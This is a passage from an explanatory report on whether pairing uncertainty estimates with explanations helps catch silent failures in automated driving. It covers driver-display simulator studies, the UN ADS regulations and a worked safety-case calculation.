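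The cloud model identifies the objects, recommends keeping the lane or moving left or right, and explains why. The planner in the car keeps control throughout and follows this advice only if it leads to a feasible path. The uncertainty estimate comes first and helps determine when to request the cloud model's reasoning.

Chen and colleagues tested SIGMA in CARLA against a car without the cloud and a car that called it at fixed intervals. These were the average times to finish the route, in seconds:

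| Test | No cloud | Fixed intervals | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unknown objects | 25.9 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| One unknown object, slower driving | 48.1 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| Two unknown objects, slower driving | 55.4 | 47.6 | 45.4 |
| Junction with an unknown moving truck | Always failed | 23.4 | 17.3 |

In the test with four unknown objects, SIGMA called the cloud twice, while the car that called at fixed intervals did so four times. In the slower tests, SIGMA's success rate was close to 100% and up to about 6 percentage points above the next best, a difference of about two runs out of 30.

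Chen and colleagues argue against calling the cloud whenever the car's uncertainty is high, but they did not compare SIGMA with a car that does this. Their results show that well-timed calls can beat calls at fixed intervals in a few scripted scenes, but not that expected gain is a better trigger than uncertainty alone.

The flagging in step 1 is also a weak point. It failed to flag 39% of objects whose kinds were not used in training or in choosing the threshold. If the detector is confidently wrong about an object, nothing prompts SIGMA to ask about it. The uncertainty estimates for position are better, at least on average. On recorded drives, the average position error, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.129 for the detector's most certain predictions to 0.488 for its least certain.

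Using the formula for safety raises another problem, because it compares the best paths in two different versions of the scene and so counts information as valuable when it lets the car drive more freely. If one draw put an obstacle further into the lane and raised the cost to 150, that draw would count as −0.5 and make a call less likely, even though the car would badly need that information. Comparing the old and new plans in the same scene would avoid this.

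In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Ho (2026) ran a detector at low and high resolution, passed both results to the same driving software, and scored both decisions against the true scene. In one test with a simple braking controller, the higher resolution changed the score in only 273 of 3,376 frames, which supports the idea that most extra computation doesn't change the decision.

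However, across their tests, 34% to 62% of the changes made the decision worse. In one frame, the higher resolution revealed a bus that the lower resolution had missed, but the software misjudged its position and braked hard even though the bus was outside the car's path. Chen and colleagues assume that the cloud's answer is more accurate and its advice reliable. A vision-language model may improve decisions more often than a higher resolution does, but developers would have to measure that.

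### BADAS-2.0, a collision predictor with heatmaps and reasons

BADAS-2.0, which Goldshmidt and colleagues developed at the dashcam company Nexar, predicts from video whether the car is about to crash. It gives a score, a heatmap and a written reason, so it seems well suited to testing whether explanations catch errors. They trained it on 178,500 labelled videos. On 888 clips of rare situations, such as animals on the road or fog, it warned of 91.3% of the events, but only 78.9% of those involving animals. On another test set, its false-alarm rate was 4.6%.

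The heatmap averages attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each part of the video. A separate vision-language model, BADAS-Reason, writes the text. It receives the frame with the highest risk score, with boxes around the regions the heatmap highlights, and produces a sentence about the hazard and a short command to the driver. BADAS-Reason therefore describes a scene the predictor has marked, without direct access to the reasons for the score. Goldshmidt and colleagues suggest that future explanations should come from the same internal features as the score.

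The commands in the model's text exactly matched human-written ones in 43.6% of 887 cases, up from 12.2% before fine-tuning. This probably understates the text's accuracy, because "brake now" would not count as a match for "brake immediately".

The heatmap's brightest point fell inside a box that people had drawn around the danger in 52.4% of 1,894 clips, compared with 11.5% for a random point. A smaller version of the predictor, BADAS-2.0-Flash, reached 72.1%.

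Goldshmidt and colleagues did not test whether either kind of explanation looks different when the predictor is wrong, so their results don't show how many missed collisions or false alarms the explanations would expose. The results are a reason for caution about treating a convincing heatmap as a sign of a reliable predictor. The smaller version's heatmaps matched people's judgement much more often than the full version's, but its false-alarm rate was 9.7%, about twice as high, and it warned of slightly fewer events.

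## Drivers and failures the system does not report

BADAS-2.0 gave no warning of about 9% of the rare events in its test, so a driver relying on it would have had to notice those dangers without help. A driving system can also fail without warning that it has failed. If its networks all make the same mistake, an alarm based on their uncertainty does not go off either.

A person may still catch the failure by comparing the road with what the system has detected or plans to do. If a display puts boxes around the parked cars but not around the pedestrian stepping out between them, the driver has a reason to brake. The driver's eyes are also a more independent check than a second output from the same network, because they don't depend on its training data. But this only works if the driver is looking, and the phone that distracted the operator in Tempe could have distracted her from a display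 as well.

### Six failures without an alarm

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026; not the *REDOUBT* team) staged silent failures for 48 drivers in a moving simulator. The simulated car had Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road, so strictly speaking it had no ADS.

Each driver used one of four versions of a display that projects graphics onto the view ahead:

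- no graphics
- detected objects, with a coloured box and a label around each one
- the planned path, as a green line covering the next three to five seconds, with shading for the safety margin
- both the detected objects and the planned path

Wang and colleagues left out confidence scores to avoid overloading the drivers. Their experiment tested two kinds of explanation, separately and together, so its results apply only by analogy to pairing explanations with uncertainty estimates.

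Each driver faced six failures in one continuous drive. Three involved visible hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three involved hazards that were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. The hazard or the first clue to it appeared 8 to 15 seconds ahead. The experimenters, rather than a real network, drove the routes in the CARLA simulator and recorded them, then created the failures by leaving out boxes or drawing the planned path through the hazard. The display therefore always showed the staged failure accurately, which a real system's display might not do.

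The study counted a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. The summary of results covers 218 events, although six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events (85%), with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare.

### What the displays changed

At night, drivers had 0.6 seconds less to spare than by day, and their odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times lower, assuming the usual logistic model. A driver who would succeed 95% of the time by day would succeed only about 56% of the time at night. Drivers had about a second more to spare when the hazard was visible than when it was hidden.

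The displays mainly affected what drivers reported in questionnaires after each event. One questionnaire covered situation awareness, which means knowing what is nearby, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. These are the differences from the group without graphics:

| Display | Situation awareness (average 5.2) | Trust (average 45.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | +0.61 | No clear difference |
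| Planned path | No clear difference | +15.5 |
| Both | No clear difference | +20.8 |

Drivers who saw the combined display also rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than drivers who saw only the detected objects. Wang and colleagues suggest the combined display may have overloaded people, but did not measure workload.

They found no statistically clear direct effect of the displays on takeover success. They did find an indirect effect, using a path analysis that separates what a display does through awareness from what it does in other ways. Showing detected objects raised awareness by 0.84 on the model's scale, and each unit of awareness raised takeover success by 0.51, so the indirect effect is the product, about 0.43. The last column below adds the two published estimates:

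| Display | Effect through awareness | Remaining direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

For the planned path, the direct and indirect effects cancel out. The direct estimates are very imprecise, so this may be chance, but the indirect effect alone doesn't show that the planned path helped. Only the detected objects had a clear indirect effect on the time to spare.

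The link between awareness and success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had taken over in time. Success may have made them feel they had been more aware, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. Their discussion also describes a "night-time vigilance effect", with higher awareness in the dark, but their table shows awareness 0.25 points lower at night.

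The published tables omit the most important figure here, the share of failures that drivers caught with each display. They also don't compare how often drivers using each display took over when nothing was wrong, the equivalent of a false-alarm rate. The study had only 12 drivers per display and reported a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Each driver also had a practice failure beforehand, so they knew what to look for.

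An earlier experiment, *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield* (Jung, Labriola and Baek, 2023), also studied silent failures. According to Wang and colleagues, the projected path did improve drivers' takeovers in that experiment. However, the hazards were simpler.

### Displays of confidence

In experiments, showing drivers the system's confidence has improved takeovers more clearly, but mostly for failures that a display or an alarm could signal. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed some drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers without the symbol. They also trusted the system more and were more aware that it could fail.

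Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, tested a more detailed display on 34 drivers. During a 20-minute simulated motorway trip at 70 mph, the drivers worked on a visual search task on a tablet. One group also had an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. In the thickest fog, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle and issued a takeover request seven seconds before the collision. The averages were:

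| Measure | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time until the driver reacted | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The difference in reaction time was not statistically clear, but drivers with the heartbeat steered around the vehicle less abruptly and left a larger margin. Eye tracking suggests this was because, in the 40 seconds of thick fog before the request, they moved about 22 percentage points of their viewing time from the tablet to the road, while the other group hardly changed its behaviour. Trust also fell as the fog thickened among drivers with the heartbeat, but not in the other group.

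This is good evidence that drivers can use an uncertainty estimate if it rises before the failure. But the heartbeat followed the simulated visibility, not a network's uncertainty, so it was bound to be high when the car met the stopped vehicle. If it had followed a network's uncertainty, it would have stayed near 50 during a silent failure caused by a confident mistake.

It is unclear whether a reassuring display would make such a failure worse. Drivers with the heartbeat completed fewer search tasks than the other group even in clear air, so a low reading did not make them less attentive than having no display. But in an earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues, which Kunze and colleagues describe, drivers who saw certainty displayed as seven bars spent longer looking away from the road than drivers without the bars, though they still took over faster.

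Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, distinguished between failures that drivers could anticipate from cues outside the car and failures without such cues. She compared a continuous display of the automation's reliability, a takeover request six seconds before the failure, and no display. The reliability display and the request both improved takeovers. Drivers appeared to take over sooner and better with the reliability display than with the request, but she reports this advantage only for failures with outside cues, which an attentive driver has the best chance of noticing unaided.

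### Confidence and explanation on one display

The closest thing to a paired display shows the system's predictions and how uncertain they are. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) tested this in two online studies. In the first, 280 people compared ways to show uncertainty in a predicted path, including colour, transparency and a cone that widens with distance, and colour worked best. In the second, 238 people watched a video of a real drive with predictions from a working prototype. Showing the car's planned path increased trust, and showing the predicted paths of other vehicles made people feel safer. Because viewers of a video can't take over the driving, the results don't show whether the display would help anyone prevent a crash.

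Colley and colleagues also describe an earlier display that showed uncertainty as part of its visualization of detected objects. It raised situation awareness without raising trust, which seems better for supervision than the reverse.

Testing confidence estimates paired with explanations requires four conditions: no display, confidence alone, an explanation alone, and both. None of these experiments compared all four, and such a study may not exist yet. Drivers would have to face some failures where the system displays high confidence and some where it displays low confidence, since an explanation should help most when the system is confident for an unsound reason. The study would also need many more drivers than the simulator studies had. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in successful takeovers from 75% in one group to 90% in another, researchers would need about 100 drivers per group,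 or 400 across the four conditions, if each driver faced one high-confidence failure and one low-confidence failure.

### More trust, and more work

Trust should follow the system's reliability, as it did in the fog experiment. More worryingly, drivers in *From Awareness to Intent* who saw the car's planned path trusted the system 16 to 21 points more, even though they gave these ratings after failures in which the car had been about to hit something. They may have valued being able to see the mistake coming, but there is no clear evidence that they caught more mistakes. Colley and colleagues mention a related finding from *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) that a highly transparent system can keep trust from falling after a malfunction. Whether that is desirable depends on how likely the malfunction is to happen again.

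People also judge a car's driving partly by its explanations. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives with accurate or faulty explanations. Faulty explanations lowered confidence in the car's driving, although the driving was identical. A plausible explanation could likewise make bad driving look better, which I think is more dangerous because a silent failure would then be harder to notice.

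Displays also take effort to watch. In the fog experiment, drivers who had the heartbeat display reported significantly more effort and spent about 12% of their viewing time on it before the takeover request. A follow-up by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, displayed a separate uncertainty for each of several vehicle functions, but the added workload limited the benefit. This result is relevant to pairing uncertainty estimates with explanations because telling a driver which function is uncertain is a simple explanation of the uncertainty.

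Explanations have a similar drawback. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes a study in which showing the predicted paths of other road users increased drivers' mental load. Drivers also disagree about how much they want to know. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) mentions interviews in which drivers were sharply divided over uncertainty displays.

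### Remote operators, engineers and assessors

These experiments tested drivers, passengers or people watching videos, so their results apply to other groups only by analogy. A remote operator is in some ways worse placed than a driver, because the operator sees the road through the car's cameras, with a delay, and may be responsible for several cars. If operators look at a car only when it requests help, they may never notice a failure it doesn't report. The findings on workload probably apply to operators who monitor cars continuously, but the takeover times don't.

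*Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) examines the factors that affect how well teams supervise automated vehicles, and treats these teams as a safety barrier in emergencies. It studies the work of the whole team, and an experiment is still needed to test whether seeing the system's confidence or its reasons helps operators catch failures.

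Safety engineers have more time than drivers. They can replay a recording, and if it has labels for the real objects, software can find every missing box. The attention needed to watch an extra display matters much less to them. But a plausible, unfaithful explanation could mislead them just as easily, because more time doesn't help if they have no reason to doubt it. The nearest evidence on engineers is the small CLUE study, in which machine-learning students predicted when a model would be certain on tasks unrelated to driving.

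Approval assessors may be more likely than engineers to trust a system wrongly, because they often have to judge material that the developer has selected. Researchers could test assessors on recorded drives containing known failures that the system did not report. One group would receive uncertainty estimates, another explanations, a third both and a fourth neither. The researchers would then count how many failures each group found and how many sound decisions it wrongly rejected.

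## What regulators ask for, and where the pair could serve as evidence

Approval assessors work from rules that determine what kind of evidence counts, and the most important new ones come from the United Nations. On June 24, 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers have to submit a safety case. Uncertainty estimates and explanations could both serve as evidence in it, but the rules don't appear to require either, and they provide no test of the pair.

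### Two treaties and two start dates

The World Forum adopted one set of technical requirements in two legal forms, as the security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty. Authorities in countries that apply it approve vehicle types and recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty, which leaves each country to write the requirements into its own law. A country can then run its own approvals or let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

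This helps to explain the confusion about the start date, which some reports put about a month after the vote and others in January 2027. January is right for Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the treaty's members on July 30, about a month after the vote, which began a six-month period for them to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around January 30, 2027. François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, also gave January 2027 in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

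Regulation No. 26 has no common start date. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the vote establishes a global technical regulation, and each country should then begin its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that can't do so must explain why in writing. The vote therefore placed no immediate duty on manufacturers in the United States, which belongs to the 1998 treaty.

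### What manufacturers have to provide

Both regulations require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under draft guidance summarized in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, manufacturers are expected to explain how they apply this standard, and no single approach is presumed to be better. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, objected in its comments on the draft that comparing an ADS with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria.

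The pair could contribute to each of the main requirements, at least in principle:

| Requirement | What the manufacturer provides | Possible use of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Audited processes for controlling risk throughout the system's life | A routine for reviewing decisions that set off either alarm |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that the ADS meets the safety requirements | Evidence for claims about the runtime monitor |
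| Credible testing | Results from simulation, test tracks and real roads | Help in choosing scenes, and a check on the simulator |
| In-service monitoring | Reports of serious events and of longer-term trends | Alarm rates as an early sign of trouble |
| Data storage | Records of safety-relevant data | Recalculating both signals after a crash |

Uncertainty estimates could help soonest in testing. Simulation results apply to the road only if the driving network responds to simulated images much as it does to real ones. GlobalAutoRegs lists a June 2026 proposal that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. To find such limitations, engineers could recreate recorded drives in the simulator and compare how much an ensemble of driving networks disagrees on matching real and simulated images. If the networks disagreed much more about simulated rain than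 about real rain, the simulated rain would be a poor test. Low disagreement on both wouldn't prove the simulator realistic, because the networks could all fail to detect the same difference.

GlobalAutoRegs lists a May 2026 data storage proposal to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, the Uber software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so this window would have covered the whole sequence. Investigators could run the stored images through the network again and calculate a heatmap and an uncertainty estimate that the car never produced while driving.

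But they would need the exact software version and every input that affected the decision, including anything the network carried over from earlier images. For a model that samples its answers at random, they would also need the random numbers. Otherwise the network might produce a different steering angle the second time, and the heatmap would explain a decision that the car didn't make. A sensible procedure would first check that the replay reproduces the original command.

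For in-service monitoring, the pair would have to compete with simple indicators that already perform well. In October 2026, the European Commission presented tests of such indicators on data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and the time to collision with 0.832. Neither indicator needs access to the driving network. A small gap is expected just before a crash, so these figures may be weak evidence of early warning. Still, a developer who proposed ensemble disagreement or heatmap scores as an early indicator would have to show that they add information beyond the distance to the vehicle ahead, much as the audit of motion-planner monitors compared internal signals with the planned path.

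### Uncertainty and explanation in the UN rules

NHTSA lists six topics that the draft covers: general driving requirements, interactions with users, safety management, the manufacturer's testing, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. The list doesn't include a duty to quantify a model's uncertainty or to explain individual decisions. The full text could still contain a narrower provision, but the UN's own plans for further work suggest that the rules leave a gap for learned systems.

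Japan described this gap in October 2026, in a paper on end-to-end systems that GlobalAutoRegs summarizes. The paper raises concerns that it is hard to see how these systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues first, then discussing possible requirements, and only then amending the rules. This sequence suggests that the rules do not yet require manufacturers to explain a network's decisions.

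Explanations could help with visibility and root causes if they are faithful. Uncertainty estimates would help less with Japan's list, although investigators might use high disagreement to identify the decisions that are hardest to reproduce.

Uncertainty has also entered the UN's discussions through papers that China submitted to the World Forum's group on AI in March 2026. The papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* include *Uncertainty Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles*, *From Prediction to Planning*, which is on "comprehensive uncertainty management", and one on measuring SOTIF risk while the car is driving. They are discussion papers, not draft requirements. China's representative also said that its national regulation would build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

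The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system that would regulate AI through a company's processes instead of technical requirements. It would cover training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in operation. One of its stated advantages is that it avoids AI test procedures for each product. Under this proposal, an auditor might ask whether the company has a procedure for assessing its model's uncertainty, but might never ask whether the resulting alarm catches failures, because that is a question about the product.

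Some manufacturers may see no need for special rules. In *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, told the UN working party that existing vehicle regulations were still effective for AI as cars then used it. That was before vision-language models began planning paths, and OICA has since taken part in work on the new rules.

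The UN plans a second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029. Its terms require any new provisions to be performance-based and technology-neutral, so the UN is unlikely to require ensembles or heatmaps. A requirement that a monitor catch a set share of failures at a set false-alarm rate would fit these terms better and would let manufacturers decide whether they need one signal or two.

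Change could come sooner through the guidance that accompanies the rules. This guidance covers what evidence manufacturers can use to meet each requirement, and the working party hopes to have it adopted in March 2027. Regulators could use it to describe an acceptable test of an uncertainty estimate or an explanation, without making either compulsory.

### Other laws and standards

The European Union adopted its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022 and amended them in March 2026. Besides performance tests, the rules require documents from the manufacturer showing that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk in relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system. As under the UN rules, a developer could include the pair in these documents as evidence.

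The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring explanations. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output, and must declare the systems' accuracy. However, vehicles under EU type approval are exempt from most of the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Those rules could require carmakers to provide explanations, but the Act doesn't do so directly.

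Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a standard for outcomes. The government can authorize a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, and the safety principles under the Act must aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves technical details to later regulations and guidance, and it doesn't require uncertainty estimates or explanations for authorization.

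Two voluntary standards deal more directly with the evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case and lists the topics it should cover, but sets no minimum level of performance for the product. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the existing road-vehicle standards to AI components and calls for a structured argument that each one is safe enough. A developer could use uncertainty estimates or explanations as evidence under either standard, but following a voluntary standard doesn't amount to regulatory approval.

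In the United States, manufacturers mostly certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. Consumer Reports warned that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing, and plans to accept comments until July 31, 2027.

### The advocates' argument

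Supporters of the pair argue that a test drive shows only what the car did in one scene, while an assessor has to judge whether it will do as well in scenes that nobody tested. High uncertainty can indicate that a result may not hold in other scenes, and a faithful explanation can reveal an unsound reason behind a correct decision. The car that stopped for brake lights, for example, would pass every red-light test with traffic ahead of it.

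Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel apply this thinking to end-to-end driving. They treat explanations as relevant to safety as well as passengers' trust, and discuss them alongside the system's uncertainty. Their example of the altered speed sign shows what an explanation could add when the car signals no uncertainty, although they don't measure how often that happens.

Kuznietsov and colleagues turn the idea into a framework called SafeX. It brings together five uses of explanation that they found in their review:

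- models that people can understand by design
- simpler surrogate models that imitate a complex one
- monitoring of the system in operation
- additional explanations alongside the driving output
- validation with the help of explanations

SafeX is meant to give users explanations and help keep the AI models safe. It is broader than the pair because uncertainty is not one of the five uses, though an uncertainty alarm could be part of the monitoring. It is also a plan for combining components, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence that the combination catches more failures.

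### Why assessors might prefer measured behaviour

A sceptical assessor could reply that only the car's behaviour matters to people on the street, not its heatmaps or how convincing its reasons are. Regulators largely share this emphasis on outcomes. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the British law firm Shoosmiths, describes the UN rules as a shift from prescriptive requirements towards an outcomes-based model. AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft's focus on performance-based requirements.

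The difficulty is that serious failures are rare. If they occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a developer needs enough failure-free miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3/λ

Demonstrating a rate of no more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A major update to the driving model could make the developer start again. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), which the World Forum adopted in June 2024, recommends that updates to AI functions not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. Assessors therefore have a reason to accept evidence other than miles driven.

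But the pair is still hard to test because failures are rare. To show that an alarm catches 90% of failures, the developer needs failures to test it on, and a good ADS produces very few on the road. Simulators and deliberately damaged networks can produce many, as in the DAVE-2 experiments, but these failures may not resemble the ones that matter after approval.

I think the more serious objection is that explanations may mislead assessors. The film-review tests showed that explanations can pass almost every random check without guaranteeing the prediction, so an assessor who saw only those checks could be misled. Convincing explanations could also make poor driving look better. A developer can produce this effect without intending to deceive, by picking the clearest heatmaps to submit.

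Independent checks would reduce this risk. After the developer has fixed the explanation method and the alarm thresholds, assessors could choose the scenes themselves, including some in which the car is known to have failed. They could also erase the object named in an explanation and see whether the decision changes. Uncertainty estimates are easier to check, because assessors can compare them with the errors on scenes that the developer hasn't seen.

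Access to the network could become a problem, though. In October 2026, Britain presented initial thoughts on approving an ADS as a separate unit, which a supplier could sell to several carmakers. One of the challenges it listed was that companies might withhold information. Computing gradient heatmaps requires the network's weights, and a faithful comparison with an ensemble requires details of the training. An assessor who receives only the finished heatmaps can't repeat the calculation.

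### A sample safety-case argument

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless shuttle in one district, in daylight and at up to 50 km/h. Its main claim is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk under these conditions. The part of the argument that involves the pair could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | State of the evidence today |
|---|---|---|
| A. The planner rarely fails | Simulation, track and road tests | Developers can collect it with established methods |
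| B. The uncertainty alarm catches at least 80% of the planner's failures in time | Recall on new failures, at a fixed false-alarm rate | Good for small steering networks in simulation, thin for complete planners |
| C. The explanation alarm catches failures that the uncertainty alarm misses | A count of which alarm caught each failure, at equal false-alarm rates | **Missing** |
| D. The explanations are faithful | Erasure tests, or proofs for small networks | Partial, and mostly from outside driving |
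| E. After an alarm, the shuttle stops safely | Track tests with artificially triggered alarms | Developers can collect it with established methods |
| F. False alarms don't create more risk than the alarms remove | Long periods of safe driving with the monitor on | Rarely measured |

Sub-claim C is the reason to pair uncertainty estimates with explanations. The closest evidence for it comes from ThirdEye and the ensembles on the mutated steering networks, but their thresholds were not comparable. The test of mismatches in Alpamayo had no uncertainty alarm for comparison.

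The effect of this gap is easy to calculate. Let λ be the planner's failure rate, R the share of failures that at least one alarm catches, and s the share of those alarms that lead to a safe stop. The rate of failures that nothing handles is then:

λ × (1 − R × s)

Take invented figures of one planner failure in 10,000 hours and a safe stop after 95% of correct alarms. If the uncertainty alarm has a recall of 80% and the explanation alarm 60%, as in the earlier example, the result depends on how far they overlap:

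| Overlap between the alarms | Joint recall | Hours per unhandled failure |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation alarm adds nothing | 80% | About 42,000 |
| Their misses are independent | 92% | About 79,000 |
| The explanation alarm catches every failure that the uncertainty alarm misses | 100% | 200,000 |

Two shuttles with the same two recalls could therefore differ in safety by a factor of almost five. Without evidence for sub-claim C, a cautious assessor would use the 42,000-hour figure. The company would then get no credit in the calculation for the explanation alarm, but the false alarms it raises would still count against the company under sub-claim F.

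How much credit the explanation alarm could get depends on the number of failures in the test. With 50 failures, the uncertainty alarm would miss about 10. If the explanation alarm caught 6 of those, the company could claim with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 30% of such misses. Assuming the uncertainty alarm catches exactly 80% of failures, the joint recall would be about 86%, with one unhandled failure in 55,000 hours. With 200 failures, the uncertainty alarm would miss about 40. If the explanation alarm caught 24 of those, the lower limit would rise to about 46%, and the estimate would be one unhandled failure in about 65,000 hours. Only failures that the uncertainty alarm misses contribute to the lower limit, so the better that alarm is, the more failures the company has to collect.

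The argument could fail on sub-claim F even if the evidence for C is good. The draft UN rules require an ADS to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic, as Consumer Reports notes, and a shuttle that stopped at every alarm would struggle to comply. With one-second windows, even the strict thresholds of the steering ensembles would produce about four false alarms an hour. The company could have the shuttle slow down at a single alarm and stop only if the alarm persists, but it would then have to measure recall and safe stops again under that rule.

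The company could also drop the explanation alarm and use explanations only for diagnosis, as part of its safety management. The evidence would then be a record of failures, the causes the explanations suggested, and the results of retraining. I think this use is easier to defend at present.

No manufacturer appears to have published evidence for sub-claim C in an approval or a safety case. Companies such as Waymo and Aurora have described how they structure their safety cases, but such descriptions don't show which failures an uncertainty alarm and an explanation alarm each detected. Much of what a manufacturer submits for approval stays confidential, so a regulator may have seen such evidence when outside researchers have not.
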